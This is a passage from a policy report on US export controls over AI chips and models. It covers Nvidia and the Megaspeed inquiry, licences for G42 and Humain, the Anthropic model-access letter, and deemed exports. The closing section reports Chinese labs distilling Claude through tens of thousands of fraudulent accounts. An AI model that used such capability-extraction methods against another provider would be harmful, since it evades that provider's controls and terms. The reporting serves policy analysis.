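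Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling and says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". It says Alice Huang left in August 2025, and it has hired an American law firm to take an inventory of its chips.

The Information, citing two people who know Alice Huang, reported that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies, worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald cautions that it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If the chip count is right, it exceeds the Center for a New American Security's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024, although the shipments may have been spread over several years.

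**Espionage.** Two sources told Reuters that Alice Huang was probably an intelligence asset, meaning someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the press allegations of espionage, and Beijing rejects them. Lawmakers said that Jensen Huang had acknowledged leaving his phones and computers with her, and that he had no indication anyone had taken anything from them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he said he had never given her sensitive information, had not believed she was a spy, and had never received a US intelligence briefing about her.

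**Pressure on the investigation.** An unnamed Commerce official told The New York Times that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the case, saying BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had given permission. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work, reportedly at the Justice Department's request. The public evidence does not show that Nvidia caused the transfer or gained from it, although the sequence of events invites suspicion. A criminal investigation is a more serious threat to a company than an administrative one. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had acted properly throughout.

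Jensen Huang's account has changed. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 1 December 2026 he told House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was doing so. Hanson also notes that the second statement left out his earlier assurance that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export laws. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he conceded at the Senate hearing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had made a similar admission under oath in private. Neither remark, as reported, identifies Megaspeed as the source.

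The new wording does not settle whether Nvidia had "knowledge" of diversion under the export rules. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but a seller can lack that belief and still have "knowledge" if it consciously disregarded the signs. After the closed session, the House committee's chairman, Brian Mast, accused Huang of this, saying the session showed "willful blindness". Mast's charge is so far a political judgement. To support it in law, investigators would need to show what Nvidia's staff knew about Megaspeed's finances, owners and data centres when they approved each sale.

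### Policing a company the government needs

The Megaspeed inquiry depended on Nvidia from the start. Commerce needed Nvidia's sales records to find out what Megaspeed had bought, and the government then asked Nvidia to count the chips. Nvidia knows its products and customers better than any agency does, but it also had a strong interest in finding every chip. BIS had few alternatives. The Center for a New American Security noted in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

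Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after investigators asked for records, but Commerce took another 17 months to blacklist the company. Megaspeed already knew about the inquiry because agents had interviewed its chief executive, so the delay was probably not meant to avoid alerting it, which is one reason prosecutors sometimes ask regulators to wait. Officials may have wanted to keep the company cooperative, or the delay may have partly reflected the department's wider reluctance to add to the Entity List during the trade truce with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the responsibility on Commerce, which he said "has the pen", and Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "might have delayed it".

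A private "no sell" list could not make up for the delay, because Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia. An Entity List entry would have been notice to every supplier in the world, including resellers and rival chipmakers, to stop selling.

The government's part in Jensen Huang's return is the clearest sign of a conflict of interest. Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of office, and Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. At the time, the Justice Department was investigating one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The administration may have had honest reasons, since the country relies on Nvidia's chips and leaving the company without a leader could also have been a risk. But the board treated the government's assurance as settling the national security question before either the criminal inquiry or its own investigation had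 finished. A smaller supplier under similar suspicion would be unlikely to get the same help.

Senators from both parties have drawn the connection. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes their opening statements. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether such companies could be trusted without permanent oversight. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked "why our government let him do that".

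Nvidia has responded by creating a board committee on export controls and appointing a chief compliance officer and a vice-president for global intelligence. It is also expanding Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that it says can help detect smuggling. These steps could make diversion harder, but Nvidia would remain the main source of information about its own customers. BIS could rely less on Nvidia by requiring operators to report chip serial numbers directly to BIS and by sending its own inspectors to check a random sample. Both measures would need more staff and the consent of governments such as Malaysia's.

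The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department regulates chip exports, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

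## Conditions on foreign compute partnerships

American officials negotiated terms with G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), before large chip shipments began, whereas US investigators began asking about Megaspeed only after it had started buying chips on a large scale. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee wanted G42 considered for the Entity List. Since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, while Malaysian data-centre operators with no Chinese connection now need one.

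### G42's Chinese suppliers and investments

G42's chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, according to Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. Decisions about the company therefore also involve an allied government.

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate G42 (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military-civil fusion, and that a corporate affiliate, DarkMatter, developed spyware. He also pointed to G42's dealings with Huawei and with the genetics company BGI, some of whose subsidiaries BIS had put on the Entity List. He named 13 subsidiaries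 and affiliates for possible listing and asked for an explanation within a month for any that BIS decided not to list.

The letter describes connections and a risk of diversion, but it does not identify any chip or other controlled item that reached China through G42. BIS could have listed the company anyway, because the legal standard requires only a significant risk, but it did not.

G42 had already begun to cut its Chinese ties. White House officials reportedly raised their concerns with Sheikh Tahnoun in June 2023, according to the Washington Institute. In December Xiao said G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data-centre equipment (Fortune, 2023). He maintained that G42 had always handled data carefully, but told the Financial Times it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 G42's investment arm said it had sold all its Chinese holdings,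 including a stake in ByteDance worth an estimated $100 million.

G42's promise about Huawei is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can examine the racks and purchase records. The sale of the holdings is harder to judge without knowing who bought them. If another fund controlled by the same family bought the ByteDance shares, they would leave G42's accounts, but the Emirati interest in ByteDance would be unchanged.

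### Microsoft's assurances

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In announcing the deal, Microsoft (2024) said that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern the companies' work on security and compliance. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42. In a fuller account published in November 2025, Microsoft describes it as a binding framework that the two companies drew up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers.

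Microsoft would be the obvious party to enforce the agreement if G42 broke it, but Microsoft owns part of G42 and would lose money if the US government cut the company off. Microsoft also has a lot to lose if it ignores a breach, because it needs the government's goodwill for its own exports. The arrangement probably works best for violations too serious for Microsoft to overlook.

Lim reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because Microsoft was taking Huawei's place.

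Microsoft needed licences for its own chips in the UAE. Axios reported in December 2024 that one licence required the company to keep out people working for organisations headquartered in China. By November 2025 Microsoft had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country. In September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft converted by total processing performance (TPP), the GB300s would number about 5,000.

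### From the 2025 agreement to the first licences

The US and UAE governments announced an AI partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It centred on a planned 5-gigawatt campus, enough to run well over two million GB300s. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would lead a consortium with American partners, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

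The first large licence for G42 itself came six months later and was smaller. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Each company's limit is 2.1 billion TPP, equivalent to about 133,000 H200s and roughly five times the total that Microsoft, which had vouched for G42, had disclosed for the UAE.

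### The conditions and how to check them

The exact licence conditions are secret. The Commerce Department said only that G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to specify the security conditions. The published agreements and statements do show what the two sides were bargaining over.

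| Term | Where it appears | How an outsider could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies operate the data centres | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement on the May 2025 agreement | Read the operating contracts and see who holds the administrator accounts | Local contractors may still have physical access |
| Only approved users may log in | The reported Microsoft licence; the Microsoft–G42 agreement | Compare accounts with company ownership records, and usage logs with billing | An approved customer may pass the computing power on |
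| Nobody removes or tampers with chips | The Microsoft–G42 agreement | Visit without notice, match serial numbers and switch machines on | Chips may leave between visits |
| The recipient reports to BIS | The November 2025 licences | Compare the reports with Nvidia's shipping records and the site's electricity use | Reports may be accurate about chips and wrong about users |
| The UAE invests in American data centres of at least equal size | The White House's summary of the May 2025 agreement | Count finished American capacity that Emirati money paid for | The investment might have happened anyway |

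Counting chips is the easiest of these tasks. An inspector with Nvidia's list of serial numbers can check a random sample instead of all 35,000. If 1 per cent were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS is also better placed in the UAE than in much of Asia, because it keeps an export control officer in the country.

Checking users is much harder, and G42 has offered a new way to do it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot system, the Common Operating Picture, that uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and gives American partners a live view. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the system and pointed out that it is voluntary.

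Cryptography can make a log very hard to alter later, but it cannot show that a customer gave its true name or that every chip is connected to the system. Officials could look for unconnected chips by comparing the logs with the electricity bill, since a hall of chips doing unrecorded work would use a noticeable amount of power. To confirm a customer's identity, they would still need to check who owns the customer and who pays it. Helberg's description also covers only the clusters that G42 owns and uses, not those that American companies run on the same campus.

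The investment term is the least precise. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion, which would take about a quarter of its annual output over the ten years originally announced. BIS also cites more than $1 trillion of existing Emirati "foreign direct investment" in the United States. That figure can hardly be correct under the usual definition, because Commerce Department statistics put Japan, the largest direct investor, at about $820 billion at the end of 2024. It probably includes ordinary shareholdings or promises. A promise to match the UAE's data centres megawatt for megawatt would be much easier to audit than a dollar amount.

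### Buying without a licence

BIS changed the terms on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rule, which moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries but kept the licence requirement for AI chips unless the recipient and all end users are on a new approved list. The list has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
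- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule helps G42 but weakens Washington's control over the company. Chips that G42 bought under the November 2025 licence are still subject to that licence's security and reporting terms, but G42's entry on the approved list sets no such terms for new purchases. For those, BIS would have to rely on G42's promises, the agreement with Microsoft and the threat of taking the company off the list.

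Approval does not override the general rules on forbidden end uses and end users. G42 would also still need a licence for new chips at a site that exceeded the November 2026 limit on remote access by Chinese companies.

G42 will stay on the list after April 2027 only if it becomes a "U.S. company" or successfully applies to remain. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS does not define the term. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) reports that G42 has been considering selling shares to American investors. Selling a minority stake would not be enough if BIS applied the headquarters test it uses for Chinese companies. Moving G42's legal home to the United States might be enough, even if Sheikh Tahnoun kept control, and would also put G42 outside the scope of the Entity List.

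Other Emirati companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Pentagon or the Energy Department, both of which take part in ordinary licensing.

BIS attributed the upgrade to the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its trade and investment, and its improved export controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for military help. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) describes the upgrade as correcting an old inconsistency, in which a close security partner was formally classed as a serious diversion risk. Both readings fit the rule, but neither reveals much about G42, and BIS did not cite any inspection of the company's data centres.

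### Humain

Humain, backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received the same allowance as G42 on the same day. G42 had spent two years cutting ties with Chinese partners under American pressure. Humain launched only in May 2025, so it had fewer ties to cut, but it also had no record of keeping promises to do so.

Humain now faces stricter terms than G42, because the July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026. At about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 GB300s would use about 1 per cent of that capacity. Humain will therefore have to request chips repeatedly, and BIS can review its record each time. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf states. If it were extended to Saudi Arabia, BIS would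 give up these repeated reviews there too.

### What had been delivered by December 2026

No official total exists for the chips that have reached the Gulf under these deals. The companies and the Emirati government have published only partial figures.

| Recipient | Approved or planned | Publicly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | The equivalent of 81,900 A100s by November 2025 | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s installed by then |
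| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, then no fixed limit from July 2026 | A first batch of Nvidia chips in the UAE by May 2026, with no number |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | No figure |
| Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company | 16,000 Nvidia chips | Deployment reported in August 2026 |

The ambassador who announced the first batch did not name the recipient, but he was probably referring to G42's licence. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* mentions that Aleria's expansion includes a data centre in the United States, so some of its chips may be outside the Gulf.

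In early December 2026 G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, said it had finished two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus, which will provide the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, the stage at which engineers test the power, cooling and equipment. The 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the planned 5 gigawatts, and less than half of the 500 megawatts that the embassy promised on its website for 2026. A separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman was almost ready for handover, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

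Finished buildings are little evidence of how many chips are installed in them. Filling 200 megawatts would take about 110,000 GB300s, three times G42's original allowance. The remaining chips would have to come from purchases under the July rule or from American tenants.

### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

The first 200 megawatts belong to Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster named after OpenAI's American data-centre programme. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it, which would leave G42, an Emirati company, as builder and landlord.

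This does not make OpenAI a risk under US law. BIS put the company on the approved list, and renting a building in Abu Dhabi does not change where it is headquartered. Even G42's critics in Congress saw the American partners mainly as possible victims. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) warned that dealings with G42 put Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI at risk of intellectual property theft.

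Hosting a model abroad risks both theft of its weights and dependence on the host. If OpenAI filled the first 200 megawatts with GB300s, it would have the equivalent of 280,000 to 420,000 H100s there, depending on the type of calculation. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the computing power Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI has grown since then, so the share would now be smaller, but a full gigawatt would be hard to replace quickly. A host that controls the power supply, the land and the visas would then have some influence over a company on which the US government relies.

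OpenAI could limit this by training its most capable models in the United States and using the Abu Dhabi site to answer customers' questions, work it could move elsewhere fairly quickly. The published terms do not require this.

**Gulf capital.** Gulf investors have also bought stakes in AI developers. MGX, an Emirati investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, and Humain in xAI. These are minority stakes, so they do not make any of the companies foreign.

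In a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company would seek Gulf investment despite opposing large training clusters in the region. He considered the clusters more dangerous than the investment because building them there hands over part of AI's supply chain, but he conceded that investors gain soft power when companies hope they will invest again. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every year may find it awkward to refuse an investor who also wants a data centre.

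Two earlier cases suggest how US officials handle such money. G42 was both an investor in Cerebras, an American chip designer, and its main customer. Cerebras had to postpone its stock-market listing while regulators examined the connection, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Officials eventually cleared G42's investment with non-voting shares. GlobalFoundries makes chips for American defence, and Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala has been its main shareholder for over 15 years. In both cases the government dealt with the risk by limiting what the investor could control or see. The same approach should work for an AI developer with passive shareholders. It does less to address Amodei's concern, because no rule can stop a company from wanting to please possible future investors.

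### The argument over the deals

Supporters argue that the Gulf states will build large data centres in any case, so the United States should make sure they use American chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this "compute diplomacy". Some evidence supports the argument. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and its Chinese shareholdings, which years of American complaints alone had not achieved. ServerNews notes that Huawei has since tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE.

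Washington also has leverage over a partner that depends on American chips, because the partner's data centres need new chips every few years and Washington can block their export. Supporters add that the region has money and energy, which American developers are short of. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy in the Biden White House, makes this case in a statement that the UAE Embassy quotes. He now advises Cisco, one of the Stargate partners.

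Critics reply that the United States is placing some of the world's most powerful computers in monarchies whose interests only partly match its own. If relations worsened, Washington could withhold new chips but could not easily recover those already there, so the buyers would keep several years of useful computing power. They also doubt that the UAE has sided with the United States, since it still trades heavily with China.

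The war with Iran added the danger of military attack, which the licence debate had largely ignored. ServerNews reported that Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and that Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Conditions that require guards and locks protect chips against theft but not against missiles. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that state-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect their staff. The war therefore does not seem to have stopped the project, though it strengthens the case for keeping irreplaceable work elsewhere.

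On balance, the case for selling to G42 under licence is good, because officials got real concessions, the quantities were limited, and each new application gave BIS another chance to check on the company. The case for selling without a licence is much weaker. G42 had held its large allowance for less than eight months and its first chips had arrived at most a few months earlier, which left little time to find out whether the conditions worked.

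### Money for the president's family

Emirati investors have also done business with companies linked to President Trump's family. Three transactions matter most.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoun had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. They signed the deal days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. ServerNews, citing the Journal, adds that Trump later declared $263 million of income from selling part of his interest in the company.

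MGX then used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1 is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. The issuer keeps the buyer's dollars in reserve and earns interest on them. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. World Liberty announced MGX's use of the currency two weeks before Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi.

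In the July 2026 rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX to send chips to the UAE. Morgan Lewis notes that the promise appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule, so MGX still needs a licence for each transaction. It is still unusual for an export rule to single out one company for favourable treatment without giving a reason. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and called on Lutnick to testify about it.

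The White House has said that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage and that he has no conflict of interest. World Liberty has denied any connection between its deals and chip policy. The New York Times investigated the transactions in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

The order of events also gives the administration a reasonable defence. The Biden administration had approved of Microsoft's partnership with G42 and licensed chips for the UAE before World Liberty sold the stake, so the policy did not begin with the payments. But those licences went mostly to American companies and covered limited numbers of chips. Direct sales to G42, the end of its licence requirement and the favour to MGX all came after the stake sale. The war and the promised investments could explain the first two. The Commerce Department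 could answer much of the suspicion about MGX by publishing the security assessment behind its promise, if it carried one out.

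## Model weights, copied outputs, staff and investment as routes of transfer

AI capabilities can leave a company without any transfer of chips. Someone can send or steal a model's weights, a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, an engineer can explain a method to a colleague, and an investor can bring advice and contacts along with money. Depending on the route, US law may treat the AI company as an exporter that needs permission, a victim, or a suspect.

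### The control on model weights

A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, but the resulting weights can fit on a portable drive. A trillion weights stored at eight bits each take up one terabyte. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains that officials singled out weights because rivals can often read about a model's design or work it out, but training a new set of weights is much harder.

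The rule added entry 4E091 to the US control list. It covered the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). An exception covered users in 18 places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

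BIS exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. A developer that could not send its weights to a customer in Brazil could therefore have published them worldwide. The exemption still made some sense, because the leading open models were smaller at the time and a licence requirement does little once anyone can download a file.

The rule also addressed a gap in the chip controls, which do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that BIS added a warning sign for American cloud companies that train an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then hand over the weights. The subsidiary could have used the chips, but sending the finished model to Beijing would have required a licence that BIS was likely to refuse.

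For model weights, the law treated the developer as an exporter, like a company shipping chips. But no developer ever had to comply, because BIS announced two days before the licence requirement was due to start on 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule then removed 4E091 from the control list without replacing it, as Morrison Foerster reports. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Virginia can now generally train a model there and send the weights to China, unless another rule applies, such as the ban on supplying military-intelligence users.

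### Which models the threshold would have caught

The limit of 10²⁶ operations looked high in January 2025. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need more than nine months to reach it. Training Grok 4, which was released six months later, took about five times as many operations.

A threshold of this kind can miss many capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's computing needs.

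On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the statement's figure includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" in the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded that figure. If so, 4E091 would have covered Anthropic's best models but not several others that were nearly as good.

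A threshold fixed in operations also becomes looser every year, as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. McCandlish said Anthropic had been recommending a limit of 10²⁵ operations for regulating large developers since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible than a company's usual advice on regulation. Even so, a limit of 10²⁵ would only postpone the problem. A Chinese company renting 757 H200s, the most BIS's remote-access limit allows, could reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year.

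Officials could measure something closer to a model's ability. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was discussing limits that laboratories might set for themselves. He warned that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. An export rule based on loss would therefore miss a model that gained its most dangerous skills in that stage. Testing each finished model for particular skills would be more accurate, but BIS would need staff who could run the tests, and an exporter could not look up the answer as it can for a chip.

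### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

BIS controlled Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without using 4E091. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented because the letter covered access to the models as well as the models themselves.

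The letter was much broader than 4E091 had been. It did not exempt British or Japanese users, and it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans. It said this was the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because an online service rarely knows its users' nationality.

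Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* names two legal bases for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section fits a new AI model reasonably well. The other, a regulation on military-intelligence users, is harder to apply to a hospital in Denmark or an Anthropic engineer from India. The order was also hard to reconcile with BIS's older position that foreigners could use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, so lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's description.

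Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the withdrawal followed a review of the department's national security concerns. In his second letter, Lutnick said that a licence was "no longer required" for any of these transfers (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). No court had ruled on whether the first letter was lawful, so BIS could try to impose the same requirement on another developer.

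Legally, Anthropic was an exporter whose product had become subject to export controls overnight, and the letter did not accuse it of breaking a rule. Its competitors could still sell their own models abroad.

### Foreign staff and the deemed-export rule

The June letter could apply to Anthropic's employees because of the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export to that colleague's country. Place of birth does not matter. Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum are exempt.

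A Chinese citizen who joins an AI company in San Francisco on a work visa can read published papers and download open weights from her first day, because the export rules do not cover published information. Her colleagues do not have to ask whether a conference paper describes something sensitive.

She then joins a project with a university. The team has not yet published its results, but it plans to and has not accepted any restrictions on doing so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this is fundamental research, and its results are exempt. If the company gives the team controlled data about a chip, those data stay controlled even when the team is free to share its findings.

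If the company later decides to keep one of the team's training methods secret, the research exemption no longer applies to that method. She probably still needs no licence to see it, because the control list does not generally cover methods for training language models. The same is true of many of an AI laboratory's most valuable secrets. The law restricts technical data about some of the laboratory's machines far more than it restricts the laboratory's knowledge of how to use them.

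Her position changes if she moves to a team designing the company's own chip. If the design data need a licence for China, a colleague who shows her a drawing or explains it over lunch is exporting the data to China. The company must get the licence first, and BIS would fine the company if it didn't. If she had become a Canadian citizen before moving to California, the same conversation would count as an export to Canada. Once she has a green card, it would not count as an export.

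Between 12 and 30 June 2026, a foreign employee at Anthropic on a visa would have needed a licence to work with Mythos 5, a model that colleagues on the same kind of visa may have helped to build. The Pentagon has also cited Anthropic's foreign staff against the company in their separate dispute over its supply-chain designation.

The deemed-export rule works only if the employer knows it is sharing something. An employee who secretly copies files commits a different offence, and the law treats the company as a victim. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Trade-secret law suits AI methods better than export law does, because prosecutors did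 not have to show any file was on the export control list.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires neither the stronger model's weights nor an insider. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the developer's model's work or to write out the reasoning behind an answer. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

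Developers widely use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems.

In a memo to the House China committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. The published extracts contain no figures. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

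Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June the company told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the larger figures that Anthropic released in September. The last column of the table below divides each total by the length of the period it covers.

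| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
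| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks in July were about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the growth may reflect better detection. For example, the June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping months, but the September figure is five times the June figure.

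These amounts of text are small compared with a full training run but large for teaching a particular skill. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) each, they would total about 151 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, written by its R1 model, to make several much smaller models good at reasoning.

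### How good the evidence is

Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses, but its account is specific. It says it matched accounts to senior Moonshot staff and traced others to individual DeepSeek researchers. The most telling detail is that MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but accounts that were truly unrelated would be unlikely to switch together.

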